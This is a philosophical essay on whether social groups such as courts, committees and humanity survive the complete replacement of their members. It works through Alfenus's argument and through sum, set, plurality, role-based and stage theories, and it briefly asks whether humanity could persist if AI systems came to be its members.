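# Social groups that survive the replacement of all their members, and whether humanity could be one

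## The puzzle of a group whose members have all been replaced

The persistence of social groups is a problem in social ontology, the part of metaphysics that studies what social things are and what makes them what they are. Courts, clubs, armies and nations seem to survive the replacement of all their members. People sue a company over something it did before any of its present staff joined, and they speak of one parliament that has sat for centuries. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is literally true, and about what kind of thing a group would have to be to make it true. The term "social ontology" has become widely used only in recent years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), but thinkers have asked about the nature of the social since ancient Greece. A Roman lawyer gave an early argument about groups in particular while addressing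 a practical question.

### Alfenus and the replaced judges

The Roman jurist Alfenus Varus, consul in 39 BC, considered whether a trial became a different one when some of its judges were excused after the hearing and others replaced them. A lecture summary from the Collège de France treats this as a question about the identity of both the panel and the trial over time.

Alfenus's answer survives in the *Digest* (5.1.76), a collection of jurists' writings published in AD 533. He replied that the case and the court remained the same, and would have even if every judge had been replaced. A legion, he pointed out, is considered the same legion after many of its soldiers have been replaced. The people of his own day were considered the same people as a hundred years before, although nobody from that time was still alive. A ship is considered the same ship even when it has been repaired so often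 that no old plank is left. He added that if a change of parts made a new thing, we ourselves would not be who we were a year ago, since philosophers say that tiny particles leave our bodies every day and others come in from outside. He concluded that people regard a thing as the same when its *species* stays the same. The Latin word can mean form, outward appearance or kind.

The usual edition of the Latin text is Mommsen and Krueger's. The English translation edited by Alan Watson in 1985 prints their text alongside it, and Metzger's *The Digest of Justinian* collects corrections to the English. Scott's *The Digest or Pandects of Justinian* (1932) is older and freely available but calls for more caution. According to the website that hosts it, critics have often faulted it and it does not always meet scholarly standards.

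Alfenus says outright that the court remains the same, but in the comparisons and the general conclusion he uses verbs of opinion, saying that people *hold* the legion to be the same and *think* the ship is the same. That is enough for a lawyer, who only needs to know how to treat the case, but a metaphysician would want more, since people might well treat a series of similar things as one thing.

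The comparisons also support him unevenly. The legion has lost many of its soldiers but not all, so it is not a case of complete turnover, in which no earlier member remains. The people and the ship have lost everything they started with, but gradually, through deaths and births or plank by plank, whereas all the judges on a panel could step down on the same day. A ship may also be the wrong sort of thing to compare with a court. According to the Collège de France, Alfenus drew on a theory of bodies from Greek philosophers. They distinguished unitary bodies such as a stone, bodies of connected elements such as a ship, and bodies of separate elements that we merely conceive as one, such as a people. A court belongs to the third kind, since its judges have nothing comparable to the nails that hold a ship's planks together regardless of what anyone thinks.

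Alfenus's point about our own bodies is harder to answer. If replacing parts always destroys a thing, it destroys persons too, and few people will accept that. But an opponent can reply that persons survive a change of particles because of something that courts lack, such as a continuous life or a memory. In that case, Alfenus has refuted the general rule that a change of parts makes a new thing, but he has not yet shown what keeps a court in existence.

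### Three claims that cannot all be true

A small committee illustrates the difficulty. Ana chairs it, Ben is the treasurer and Cho keeps the minutes. Each year one member leaves and a newcomer takes over the vacant post, until none of the original members remains.

| Year | Chair | Treasurer | Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Cho |
| 2 | Dev | Ben | Cho |
| 3 | Dev | Eli | Cho |
| 4 | Dev | Eli | Fay |

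Suppose that in year 1 the committee promised a local school a grant every year for ten years, and that in year 4 the school asks for its money. Dev, Eli and Fay promised nothing. If the committee made the promise and is still there, however, the school seems to be asking the right party. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, points to this practical side of the question: knowing whether a group is the same before and after a change helps to settle whether the present group is responsible for a past action. (It only helps, because a new committee could also take over the debts of an old one.)

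Three claims about the committee all look reasonable:

1. The committee is its members.
2. The members in year 4 are different from the members in year 1.
3. The committee in year 4 is the same committee as in year 1.

C stands for the committee, M₁ for Ana, Ben and Cho, and M₄ for Dev, Eli and Fay. By claim 3, C is the same committee in both years. By claim 1, C = M₁ and C = M₄. Two things identical with a third are identical with each other, so M₁ = M₄, which contradicts claim 2. The contradiction requires all three claims, since any two are consistent. It also requires "is" in claim 1 to express identity. If the members only make up the committee, as bronze makes up a statue, then the committee can survive a change of members, just as the statue can survive a change of bronze, and no contradiction follows.

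The main accounts of groups differ over which step of this argument to reject. Some philosophers hold that a group is nothing more than its members, taken either as a sum (the whole that things form however they are arranged) or as a plurality (the things themselves, considered as many rather than as one). If they apply this view strictly to each year's members, they have to give up claim 3. The committee of year 4 is then a new committee with the old name, and the original ended in year 2, when Dev replaced Ana.

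Others still hold that a group consists of people but include its whole history. According to Lasagni, Effingham identifies a group with a set of ordered pairs, each joining a moment to the set of individuals who belong at that moment. The set of pairs includes both Ana's time as chair and Fay's years as secretary, and it never changes. Claim 1 is then false if "the members" means the members in any single year. If it means the whole set of pairs, claim 1 is close to true, but claim 2 is false because the set is the same in year 1 as in year 4.

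Structuralists reject claim 1. They hold that a group is a structured whole whose identity depends on how its members are related as well as on who they are. Fine and Ritchie have developed theories of this sort. On this view, the committee has three positions, or nodes, which Dev, Eli and Fay have come to occupy.

Philosophers who explain groups through roles, rules and recognition also reject claim 1, but they try to explain a group's persistence by its arrangements for successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what sets up, or "anchors", a social category from the question of what something must be like to fall under it. For example, adopting a charter might set up the conditions for being the committee's chair, and Dev's election might satisfy them. The charter can continue to set those conditions long after the people who wrote it have left.

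The debate over claim 1 is older than these theories. In 1843, John Stuart Mill took society to be the aggregate of human minds and social science to be a branch of psychology. Émile Durkheim answered in 1894 that social facts are independent of individuals and can constrain them. Claim 1 seems natural on Mill's view but not on Durkheim's, though neither was writing about committees whose members had been replaced.

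### Sameness, members and parts

Claim 3 concerns numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, rather than qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. Two new copies of a book can be qualitatively identical and are still two books, while a child and the adult she becomes are one person with very different qualities. Groups can also have one kind of identity without the other. If the town dissolved Ana's committee and founded another with the same name, rules and budget, the new committee might resemble the old one in every respect that anyone cared about and still be a different committee. Conversely, the old committee might move to another building, double its budget and change its name without ceasing to exist.

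Persistence is numerical identity over time, meaning that the thing that exists later is the same thing that existed earlier. Metaphysicians disagree about what this involves. On one view a thing endures, which means that it is wholly present at every moment at which it exists. On another it perdures, which means that it extends through time and has temporal parts with different properties. On a third it exdures, which means that what we call its history is a series of momentary objects that are counterparts of one another. Lasagni separates this dispute from the question of which changes a group can survive, because that question arises on every theory. Someone who believes in temporal parts, for example, still has to say whether the part that includes Fay belongs to the same group as the part that includes Ana.

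Membership and parthood are also different relations. Parthood is transitive, so if a finger is part of a hand and the hand is part of Cho, the finger is part of Cho. But the parts of a group's member need not be members of the group. In Lasagni's example, a judge is a member of the Supreme Court, but the judge's arm is not. She describes membership as a functional status that one has by occupying a position. Members might still be parts of the group in some further sense, as several theories say, but this needs an argument. Alfenus moved straight from planks and particles to judges, and so took for granted that replacing a member is like replacing a part.

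Ritchie, whose classification Lasagni adopts, divides social groups into two types. In an organised group (Type 1), such as a court, a team or a band, the members fill positions that stand in definite relations to one another. People belong to a feature group (Type 2), such as a social class or a gender, because they share some feature or because others think they do. Epstein has objected that this framework is too simple to capture the complexity of social groups, and he prefers to profile each group by several criteria.

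The division is still useful for the puzzle. When Ana leaves, Dev takes her empty chair, so it makes sense to call him her successor. When a left-handed person dies, no position becomes vacant, and the next left-handed child succeeds nobody in particular. An account that explains persistence by the continued filling of positions therefore hardly applies to feature groups. Lasagni confines her discussion to organised groups, partly because these are the groups philosophers usually credit with agency, and she allows that different groups may survive different changes. Some groups fit neither type neatly. A people like Alfenus's Romans has magistrates and assemblies, but most of its members hold no office and became members by birth.

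### How the turnover happens

The committee in the table changes gradually. Two of its three members carry over from each year to the next, so turnover is complete only between year 1 and year 4. Suppose instead that the turnover is sudden, with Ana, Ben and Cho all resigning on a Monday and Dev, Eli and Fay replacing them at that moment. The three claims still conflict, since M₁ and M₄ contain the same people as in the gradual case. Replacing the members one at a time does not avoid the conflict. If the committee survives each single replacement, it survives all three, because numerical identity is transitive.

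The speed of replacement can matter to whether a group survives only if survival depends on something that takes time or requires old and new members to overlap. When members are replaced gradually, Ben and Cho might teach Dev how the committee handles awkward applicants, and Dev might pass this on to Eli and Fay. After a sudden change, the newcomers have only the minutes and the charter to guide them. Some philosophers will count the shared practice as part of what makes it the same committee, and others will say that it only helps the committee work well. If the newcomers do not start until Tuesday, the committee would also have to exist overnight without any members.

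Turnover can also bring in a different kind of member. Lasagni allows groups as well as individuals to occupy positions, so a firm might replace Fay as secretary. Whether the firm can become a member depends on the node restrictions, the conditions on what may occupy a position. If the charter requires adult residents of the town, the firm does not qualify, and the townspeople must leave the post vacant or change the charter.

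Alfenus's comparisons offer little guidance on a change in the kind of member, whether gradual or sudden, because in each of them like replaces like. Soldiers replace soldiers, and new planks replace old ones. His test of a constant *species* does not clearly help either. If the word means the form of the whole, a committee of firms that meets and awards grants as before might pass. If it means kind, we would need to know whether it refers to the kind of group or the kind of member.

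Changes to a group's structure raise separate problems from changes to its membership. Amy Coney Barrett filled an existing seat when she succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the United States Supreme Court, but Italians changed the structure of their parliament when they voted in 2020 to cut it from 945 seats to 600. Ana's committee keeps its three posts throughout, so only its membership changes.

Humanity regularly goes through complete turnover. The longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's, lasted 122 years, so in about 120 years practically everyone now alive will be dead, and almost everyone living then will have been born after today. Alfenus said the same process takes a people a hundred years. If a group cannot outlive its members, then humanity has already ended many times, and the humanity of the Roman Republic is not ours. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain what makes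 humanity the same group after its members have been replaced.

Whatever has kept humanity the same group as its members were replaced, the new members have always been human beings born to earlier ones. Suppose that AI systems came to belong to humanity, first as a few members among billions of people, later as the majority, and finally as the only members. Humanity has lost all its earlier members before, but this time the members replacing them would be of a different kind. The question is whether humanity is a group that could survive that change.

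## Groups as nothing more than their members

When Ana, Ben and Cho meet as a committee, there are three people in the room, and it would be odd to count the committee as a fourth thing. Philosophers who identify a group with its members accept this. They keep claim 1 of the puzzle, that the committee is its members, so they have to explain why the committee seems to outlive its members when it doesn't.

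Part of the case for this view is its economy. Hawley (2018), in *Social Mereology*, points out that nearly everyone in the debate already accepts that the people, the set of them and their sum exist. The dispute is over which of these, if any, has the features we attribute to groups. If one of them does, we need no further kind of entity, and no account of how that entity is related to the people.

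The other part is that a group acts only through its members. Cho wrote to the school, Ana signed the letter and Ben set the money aside, and the committee did nothing beyond what these three did. Hawley is willing to suppose that a group causes something only if one of its members does. She sees nothing spooky in that, since large things generally act through their smaller parts. Her example is a book group that fits into a kitchen, makes enough noise to wake the baby and brings its members prestige in the village. We seem to be talking about one thing throughout, and if the group is a material thing made of people, it is easy to see how it can be both noisy and prestigious.

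The argument from action does not prove that a group is nothing more than its members, because a committee could be something more than its members and still depend on them for everything it does. Similarly, a statue falls only if its bronze falls, yet many philosophers deny that the statue is the bronze. Hawley claims only that these considerations make her view the default, to be held until someone produces a strong objection.

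### Sums

The sum of Ana, Ben and Cho has each of them as a part, and every part of the sum overlaps at least one of them. This is true whether they are sitting round a table or living in three different countries.

The standard theory of sums includes a principle of extensionality. A proper part of a thing is any part of it other than the whole thing. Extensionality states that if *x* and *y* have proper parts, and have exactly the same ones, then *x* and *y* are the same thing:

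∀z (z is a proper part of x ↔ z is a proper part of y) → x = y

This rules out two things with the same proper parts. It does not rule out one thing that has different parts at different times. For that we need a further principle, that a thing cannot gain or lose parts. Philosophers often pair this with mereological essentialism, the doctrine that a thing could not have had different parts from the ones it has. ("Mereology" is the study of parts and wholes.)

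If the committee is a sum that cannot change its parts, it does not survive as a committee beyond year 1. Dev is not part of the sum of Ana, Ben and Cho and cannot become part of it, so in year 2 the town gives the old name to a different sum. Oddly, the first sum still exists after Ana resigns, because Ana, Ben and Cho are all still alive. It has only stopped being a committee. On this view, the thing that promised the school the money still exists, and the school can find it by visiting the three former members.

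Later papers can give the impression that Hawley holds this rigid view. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, lists her among those who think groups are fusions, or sums, and philosophers often assume that a fusion has its parts permanently and essentially. Hawley does not make that assumption. She calls her view mereological, meaning only that members are parts of groups. She observes that organisms, artefacts and mountains all change their parts, and nobody infers that cells are not parts of organisms. Committees can change their members in the same sense, although she allows that some groups may have their founders essentially. Hanschmann, in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, also defends composite wholes whose constituents can vary.

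So Hawley's view allows the committee to persist, but does not establish that it does, because the claim that members are parts does not determine which replacements a group survives. Hawley leaves this to general theories of material things. She prefers four-dimensionalism, on which things have temporal parts, combined with the principle that any things whatever have a sum. Given both, there is an object made up of the successive trios from year 1 to year 4, another that stops when Ana leaves, and a great many others.

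According to Hawley, natural facts together with our interests and conventions determine which of these sums "the committee" refers to. Where they leave the matter open, she suggests a supervaluational treatment, on which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the name precise. If every acceptable candidate lasts into year 4, so does the committee. But a candidate that ends in year 2 is unacceptable only because the town treats Dev as Ana's successor. The sums themselves do not favour any candidate, so on this answer the committee's persistence depends mostly on the town's practice.

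### The judge's arm and the empty headquarters

According to Hawley, the view that members are parts of groups almost disappeared from philosophy for a couple of decades after Ruben attacked it in *Social wholes and parts* (1983). One of his objections was that parthood is transitive, so if Cho is part of a committee, Cho's arm is too. Uzquiano later made the same argument about Justice Breyer's arm, which he thought was plainly neither a part nor a member of the United States Supreme Court.

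Hawley agrees that a justice's arm is not a member of the Supreme Court, since it has no vote, but she sees nothing wrong with its being a part of the Court. If someone asked how many arms were parts of the Court, she thinks "eighteen" would be a better answer than "none".

Hawley's opponents can also object that a judge and the judge's arm are related to the court in very different ways, and that a theory that calls both of them parts does not explain the difference. Effingham asks for an analysis of membership in familiar terms. If being a member just meant being a part, a football team would have lungs and kidneys among its members. Hawley answers that being a part is necessary for membership but not sufficient, and that what else is necessary varies from group to group. She compares a group's members to a dog's organs. Every organ is a part of the dog, but many parts are not organs, and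 we ask physiologists rather than metaphysicians to explain the difference.

A group's rules determine who its members are. The Institute of Philosophy in London admits both university departments and individual philosophers as members. A professor in a member department is not automatically a member herself, though the Institute could have adopted a rule that made her one. Because a department can be a member, a group's members are not simply its human parts. Effingham suggests that a team's animal mascot might also be a member.

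I think this disposes of the transitivity objection.

The objection works only if a member's arm is either a full member of the group or no part of it. On Hawley's rule-based account of membership, the arm can be part of the group without being a member.

Ruben also objects that a group and its members can be in different places. At night, the International Red Cross is at its empty headquarters, not in the homes where its employees are. A thing cannot be in a different place from itself, so the Red Cross is not the sum of its people. Hindriks (2013), in *The location problem in social ontology*, adds that an organisation's designated office may be little more than a mailbox.

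Hawley replies that individuals have official locations too. Someone can vote by post in a district without being there, and can owe tax in two places at once. There is still only one person, in one place, with legal relations to other places. Likewise, if Ana's committee is registered at the town hall, then at midnight the committee is wherever Ana, Ben and Cho are asleep, and the address is a legal fact about it. Hindriks prefers to say that the people constitute the organisation without being identical to it, so that it can have properties of its own.

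Hawley's explanation requires fewer assumptions, because we need official addresses for individuals in any case. A university is a harder case, because it seems to include its buildings and equipment. She suggests that its name could refer either to the sum of its people or to the larger sum of its people and buildings. However, neither of Ruben's objections concerns replacement, so answering them does not help show that the committee still exists in year 4.

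### Sets

A set is a single abstract thing, and its elements determine which set it is: *A* = *B* if and only if *A* and *B* have the same elements. Sets avoid the problem of counting people's arms as members of the group, because Cho's arm is not an element of {Ana, Ben, Cho}, even though it is part of Cho.

Sets cannot change their elements, though. Let *A* be {Ana, Ben, Cho}, and suppose that it could exchange Ana for Dev in year 2. Dev was already alive in year 1, so the set *B*, {Dev, Ben, Cho}, already existed then and was different from *A*. After the exchange, *A* would have exactly the elements of *B*, and so would be *B*. But two things cannot become one thing, so the exchange is impossible.

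*The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (López de Sa 2007) applies the point to the US Supreme Court, which decided Roe v. Wade 21 years before Breyer joined it in 1994. A set that contains Breyer always contains him, so the court that decided the case cannot be a set that contains him.

On the simple set view, the committees of year 1 and year 4 are two different sets, and an election only changes which set has the title. The view also makes it harder to understand how a group acts, since abstract objects do not sign letters or make noise. Effingham's sets of ordered pairs deal with the problem of change by including the times of membership, but they are also abstract.

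### Pluralities and a name that moves

"Ana, Ben and Cho carried the table" can be true even if none of them carried it alone, and its truth does not require a fourth carrier. The sentence is about a plurality, the three people together. Pluralists hold that a group is its members in this sense, so a committee of Ana, Ben and Cho is just those three people. This is the most economical view because it does not require even a sum of the members. Unlike the set view, it keeps the group concrete, and it does not count Cho's arm as a member, since the arm is not one of the three.

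Pluralities have their own principle of extensionality. In Pagano's formulation, *xx* and *yy* are the same plurality if and only if everything that is one of the *xx* is one of the *yy*, and vice versa. This principle leads to the usual objection, which she calls the argument from Difference. It holds that groups are not pluralities, because a group can have different members at different times and a plurality cannot.

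To get round this, López de Sa proposes that "the Supreme Court" works like "the Chief Justice", which refers at any time to whoever holds the post. When a new Chief Justice takes over, the phrase comes to refer to someone else, but one person has not turned into another. In the same way, "the Supreme Court" would refer at any time to the people who are then its members. López de Sa later defended pluralism with Horden, and Pagano reports that they argue our words for groups and their members mislead us.

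On this proposal, "the committee" refers to Ana, Ben and Cho in year 1 and to Dev, Eli and Fay in year 4. "The committee has changed its members" is then true in the same way as "the town has changed its mayor". Claim 3 of the puzzle is false, and it seems true only because the name stays the same while the people it refers to change. If all three posts are vacant overnight, the name refers to nobody during that time.

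The school's complaint, "The committee promised us this money", can now mean two things. If "the committee" means its current members, the complaint is false. If it means the members in year 1, the complaint is true, but that alone is no reason to bill Dev. Dev, Eli and Fay must pay only if a rule passes the debt to whoever holds the posts, much as a new mayor has to honour contracts that the last one signed.

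The comparison with office-holders does not always hold. In year 4 we can say that the committee is four years old, but saying that the chair is four years old would mean that Dev himself is four. A pluralist can paraphrase the first remark as "for four years there have been people who were the committee", and similar paraphrases may be available for other such sentences. But each paraphrase drops the original sentence's apparent reference to a single thing with a long history. How much this counts against pluralism depends on how far we trust ordinary speech about groups to show what exists.

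If groups cannot outlive their members, humanity must have ended many times, which looked absurd earlier. This view makes that result less absurd. For a pluralist, "humanity" referred to some people in Alfenus's day and refers to different people now. The change involved no catastrophe, because people died, others were born, and speakers kept using the word for whoever was alive.

### Two groups with the same members

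Extensionality creates a second difficulty, which Pagano calls the argument from Sameness. Uzquiano imagines that the Senate appoints all the Supreme Court justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. The court and the committee meet at different times, have different powers and might act against each other. By Leibniz's Law, identical things share all their properties, so these seem to be two groups. Yet there is only one set, one sum and one plurality of the justices.

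López de Sa answers with a parallel case. Suppose the ethics committee elects the Chief Justice as its head. The Chief Justice and the head of the committee chair different sessions and have different powers, but they are the same person. If Uzquiano's reasoning proved that there were two groups, it would also prove that the Chief Justice and the head of the committee were two people.

Uzquiano's more careful argument has a parallel too. The ethics committee is one of the committees the Senate assembled. If it is identical with the Supreme Court, then the court is one of those committees. But none of those committees has the power to interpret the constitution, so the court lacks that power, which is false. López de Sa constructs a parallel argument. The members of the ethics committee elected its head, who is the Chief Justice, so they elected the Chief Justice. Nobody they elected presides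 when the Senate tries a president, so the Chief Justice does not preside, which is also false. Since the Chief Justice is the head of the committee, the error must lie elsewhere in the argument. López de Sa does not say where, but the false premise is probably that nobody they elected presides, because someone they elected does preside, in another capacity.

Hawley similarly defends the view that groups are sums of their members. She considers the boards of two Massachusetts transport bodies, which have the same members, and supposes that one meets on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. One way to reconcile this with there being a single group is to say that "meets on Mondays" expresses a different property with each board's name, because the people meet *as* one board on Mondays and *as* the other on Tuesdays. Another is to say that both boards, strictly speaking, meet on both days, though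 saying so would be misleading. Hawley compares the boards to Boris Johnson, who for a time was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament. She warns that anyone who insists there are two boards has equal reason to believe that the Mayor and the MP were distinct material objects in the same place as Johnson.

These replies work well for a single moment but are harder to combine with persistence. Suppose that in year 1 Ana, Ben and Cho are also the only members of a chess club. By extensionality, the committee and the club are one thing. In year 2 Dev replaces Ana on the committee, but Ana stays in the club, so the committee and the club now have different members and must be two things. If both have persisted since year 1, one thing has become two, which violates the transitivity of identity.

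A defender of sums can avoid this problem by giving up extensionality and allowing two things to share all their parts for a year, as many philosophers say a statue and its clay do. Another option is four-dimensionalism, on which the committee and the club are two objects extended in time that share a temporal part in year 1, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. This is consistent with extensionality because their other parts differ. Only groups that had the same members throughout their existence would have to be identical.

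Pluralists need neither remedy. They can say that both names referred to the same three people in year 1, and that one of the names came to refer to a different set of people in year 2. They can say this because they have already given up the idea that the committee persists. The comparison with Johnson also requires giving up that idea. When his term as mayor ended in 2016, another man became mayor, and no single person continued as mayor in a new body. If a board is related to its role as Johnson was to the mayoralty, then a board with entirely new members is a different group filling the same role.

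### Pluralities of roles

Pagano wants to keep pluralism without this drawback. She thinks different groups can have exactly the same members, which she reports that Horden and López de Sa deny. Her example is a philosophy department whose members also make up a bowling team. The department may reprimand them for rowdiness at its meetings, but they can be as rowdy as they like at the bowling alley.

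She thinks the arguments from Difference and Sameness depend on conflating the claim that a group is identical to a plurality with the claim that being a member of the group means being one of the things in that plurality. She accepts the first claim but rejects the second. She proposes that a group is a plurality of functional roles within a wider social system, and that its members are the individuals who play those roles.

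On this view, Ana's committee consists of the roles of chair, treasurer and secretary. These roles are the same in year 4 as in year 1, so the committee persists through complete turnover and extensionality still holds. The committee would persist even if all three members left on the same day. The chess club is a different group even when it has the same members, because it consists of different roles. Two towns might have committees with the same three posts, and Pagano would distinguish them by the social systems they belong to.

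This solves the puzzle by rejecting claim 1 as most people would understand it. The committee is still a plurality, but not of Ana, Ben and Cho. The arguments that made the original view attractive also apply less directly. Pagano begins by observing that groups fit into corridors and courtrooms, which is true of people but hard to believe of types of role. She can say that the committee is in the room when people playing its roles are there, but then it has a location and acts only through those people.

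She also acknowledges that the old arguments apply again to roles. Groups seem able to change their structure, and different groups seem able to have the same structure. If the town adds a fourth post to the committee, the plurality of roles is no longer the same, and by extensionality neither is the group. Pagano is inclined to think that functional kinds form a hierarchy, so that a group can survive an important change of structure by realising different lower-level kinds at different times, but she does not develop the idea. Uzquiano, in *Groups*, keeps people in the account. He holds that a group at any given time is nothing over and above some individuals as they exemplify a certain condition, such as standing in a queue. According to Pagano, he has to give up extensionality to do this, the principle that made it hard for a plurality of people to be a lasting committee.

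## Groups as successions of memberships over time

A set of people cannot survive a change of members. Several philosophers therefore treat groups as made up of times as well as people, so that Ana's departure is already part of what the committee is. On most of their theories, the committee in year 4 is numerically identical to the committee in year 1, although none of the year 1 members remain.

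### The committee as a set of pairs

Nikk Effingham's theory is the best known of these. If we treat each year as a single moment, his committee is this set of ordered pairs:

C = {⟨1, {Ana, Ben, Cho}⟩, ⟨2, {Dev, Ben, Cho}⟩, ⟨3, {Dev, Eli, Cho}⟩, ⟨4, {Dev, Eli, Fay}⟩}

In the full theory, every moment appears in exactly one pair. If the committee has no members at a given moment, C pairs that moment with the empty set, ∅.

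The elements of C are pairs, and Ana is not a pair, so Effingham needs a second sense of "member". A person is a member of C at a time if and only if she is an element of the set that C pairs with that time. Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, explains the difference by saying that a set has its elements necessarily, while a group has its members only contingently. Ana is a member of C in year 1 but not in year 2, even though C has the same elements throughout.

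Complete turnover therefore doesn't stop a group from being one thing, however fast it happens. The set {⟨1, {Ana, Ben, Cho}⟩, ⟨2, {Dev, Eli, Fay}⟩} is a set just as C is, so a committee whose members all resign and are replaced on the same Monday is one thing in the same sense as the gradually changing committee.

The theory has more trouble with groups that end. Hanschmann imagines a bouldering club that starts with three members in 2010, survives the death of one of them, grows, and folds in 2019. If sets are eternal, as philosophers usually assume, the set that Effingham identifies with the club still exists in 2020, when the club does not, so the two cannot be the same thing. Effingham suggests that such a set is located wherever the group's current members are, and that a group ceases to exist with its last member. Hanschmann replies that a thing can exist without a location, as sets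 of numbers do.

A simpler defence is that "the club ended in 2019" means only that the set pairs every later moment with the empty set. The club can then still be identical to the set, but a remark about its existence becomes a remark about its membership. The construction is also somewhat arbitrary, because pairs with the people first and the time second would make a different set that did the same job, and nothing about the club settles which of the two sets it is.

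### Sums of stages

David Copp proposed in 1984 that groups are sums of stages, which are momentary temporal parts. Some philosophers treat persons in the same way, as space-time "worms", a view that Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, describes and rejects. If Ana₁ is the stage of Ana in year 1, a theory like Copp's gives us

C = (Ana₁ + Ben₁ + Cho₁) + (Dev₂ + Ben₂ + Cho₂) + (Dev₃ + Eli₃ + Cho₃) + (Dev₄ + Eli₄ + Fay₄)

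where "+" stands for the sum. The committee does not lose its first part when Dev replaces Ana, any more than a film loses its first scene when the second begins. Unlike Effingham's set, the sum is made of people and can sign letters by way of its stages. It also stops when they do, so Hanschmann's objection does not touch it.

Wilhelm (2020), in *The Stage Theory of Groups*, fuses pluralities instead. A group-stage is a plurality of individuals at a time and a possible world (a complete way things might have been), and a group is a fusion of group-stages. If @ is the actual world, the committee's actual career is the fusion of four stages:

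- Ana, Ben and Cho at @ in year 1
- Dev, Ben and Cho at @ in year 2
- Dev, Eli and Cho at @ in year 3
- Dev, Eli and Fay at @ in year 4

Dev is a member of the group in year 2 because he is one of the people in its stage for that year. The group exists whenever it has a stage. It comes into existence when it has a stage after a period without one.

Accounts of this theory differ. Lasagni describes its stages as counterparts of one another, which suggests a series of similar but distinct groups. Wilhelm, in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, restates it without counterparts, likens it to the worm view, and says that he named it "unwisely". The better-known stage theory, Sider's, identifies a person with a single stage rather than the sum of stages. On Wilhelm's 2020 theory, the committee is one fusion, so it is strictly the same group in years 1 and 4.

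### Groups that last only a moment

Wilhelm's later theory, unlike the earlier one, resembles Sider's. It holds that a group is a plurality at a single time, and that groups X and Y are identical if and only if they exist at the same time and have the same members. The committee is therefore a different group on each of the four lines of the list above. There are far more than four groups in all, because Ana, Ben and Cho on Tuesday are a different group from Ana, Ben and Cho on Monday. Since no group lasts from one moment to the next, turnover cannot end one.

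Wilhelm uses counterparts to explain why we talk as if groups last. A counterpart of a group at another time is a group that exists then and is at least as similar to it as any other group that exists then. "The committee promised the school a grant", said in year 4, is true if and only if a counterpart of the group formed by Dev, Eli and Fay made the promise at some earlier time.

The context of the conversation determines which similarities count. If we care about who holds which post, the counterpart in year 1 is Ana, Ben and Cho, and the sentence is true. If we care about personal characteristics, the closest match in year 1 is probably Dev, Eli and Fay themselves, who were living elsewhere in the town and had promised nothing. They qualify as a group because Wilhelm counts any collection as one. He also does not define a group's counterparts in terms of its members' counterparts, so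 Ana, Ben and Cho can together be a counterpart of the present committee even if none of them resembles Dev.

This makes many ordinary sentences true, but not claim 3 of the puzzle. Hanschmann makes a similar objection to Horden and López de Sa, who suggest that a group's name can refer to a whole series of pluralities. They compare this to "the temperature is rising", which is about a series of temperatures and does not mean that ninety degrees is rising. Hanschmann replies that to survive is to go on existing, so a sentence about what a club survives has to be about one thing, or one plurality, that goes on existing, which a series of different pluralities does not provide.

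Wilhelm answers a related objection about groups that share all their members, and his answer would also apply here. He says that our intuitions about groups come from everyday conversation and from joining and leaving clubs, and that a theory respects them well enough if it gives everyday sentences the right truth values. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to keep saying "the committee has changed", but it will not satisfy someone who asked whether the thing that made the promise still exists, because the theory implies that, strictly speaking, it lasted only an instant. Wilhelm is undecided between his two theories, at least for groups with the same members.

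### Sixteen million committees

Effingham's set and the sums of stages do give the strict answer that the committee survives. Unfortunately they give it too easily.

Six people serve on the committee over the four years. They form 64 combinations, counting the empty one and the one with all six, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 ways to assign a membership to each year from these six people alone. Each of these sequences has its own set of pairs. In one, the members are Ana, Ben and Cho in all four years. In another, they are Ana, Ben and Cho in the first year, Fay alone in the second, nobody in the third and all six in the fourth. Anyone who accepts that C exists has no reason to doubt that the others do. Sums are just as plentiful if every collection of things has a sum. We could deny that scattered stages have sums, but then we would need to answer our original question of which stages belong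 together.

Each of these sequences "survives" its changes of membership exactly as C does, so C's being the same set in year 1 and year 4 cannot be what makes the committee last. C begins with the three people who made the promise, but so does the sequence in which Ana, Ben and Cho continue for four years. To press its claim, the school should go to Dev, Eli and Fay if the committee is C, and to Ana, Ben and Cho if it is the other sequence. Both sequences exist, and set theory does not determine which one is the committee.

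Wilhelm accepts a great many groups. In his view, a particular trout and a particular turkey form a group, and so do all the blue-eyed people now living in New Hampshire or Nevada. Ritchie's "Goldilocks Constraint" would exclude such groups, because it requires a theory of social groups to include those that common sense recognises and that explain something, without generating too many others. Wilhelm thinks the constraint relies too much on intuition. Some groups that we now recognise, such as people with certain mental disabilities, once seemed neither commonsensical nor explanatory, but they still existed.

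He is right that a collection can exist before anyone takes an interest in it. But even if all sixteen million sequences are groups, someone still has to say which of them is the committee the town has been talking about for four years, and why.

### What links one year's members to the next

One way to answer is to find a relation that holds between successive memberships of one committee but not between those in an arbitrary sequence. Wilhelm's relation is similarity in a context, which allows any amount of turnover but makes the answer depend on the speaker's interests. Three other candidates are shared members, causal succession and appointment by earlier members. They imply different things about whether the committee survives, depending on how its members might be replaced.

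| How the members are replaced | Shared members | Causal succession | Appointment by earlier members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaves each year, and those remaining choose a successor | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| All three name their successors and resign together | Not linked | Linked | Linked |
| All three die in an accident, and the town elects replacements | Not linked | Depends on which causes count | Not linked |

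Shared members are the easiest to check. Two of the three members carry over each year, but nobody serves in both year 1 and year 4, so the proposal must be that a chain of overlapping memberships makes a single committee. On this proposal, a committee can survive the replacement of all its members, but only if the replacement is gradual. A group with one member, such as a trust with a sole trustee, could not survive that member's replacement.

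Overlap in membership is also not enough to pick out the right sequence. In year 2 the chess club still consists of Ana, Ben and Cho. A sequence that goes from the committee in year 1 to the chess club in year 2 keeps all three members, while the committee's own sequence keeps only two. If we chose the sequence with the greatest overlap, we would mistake the chess club for the committee.

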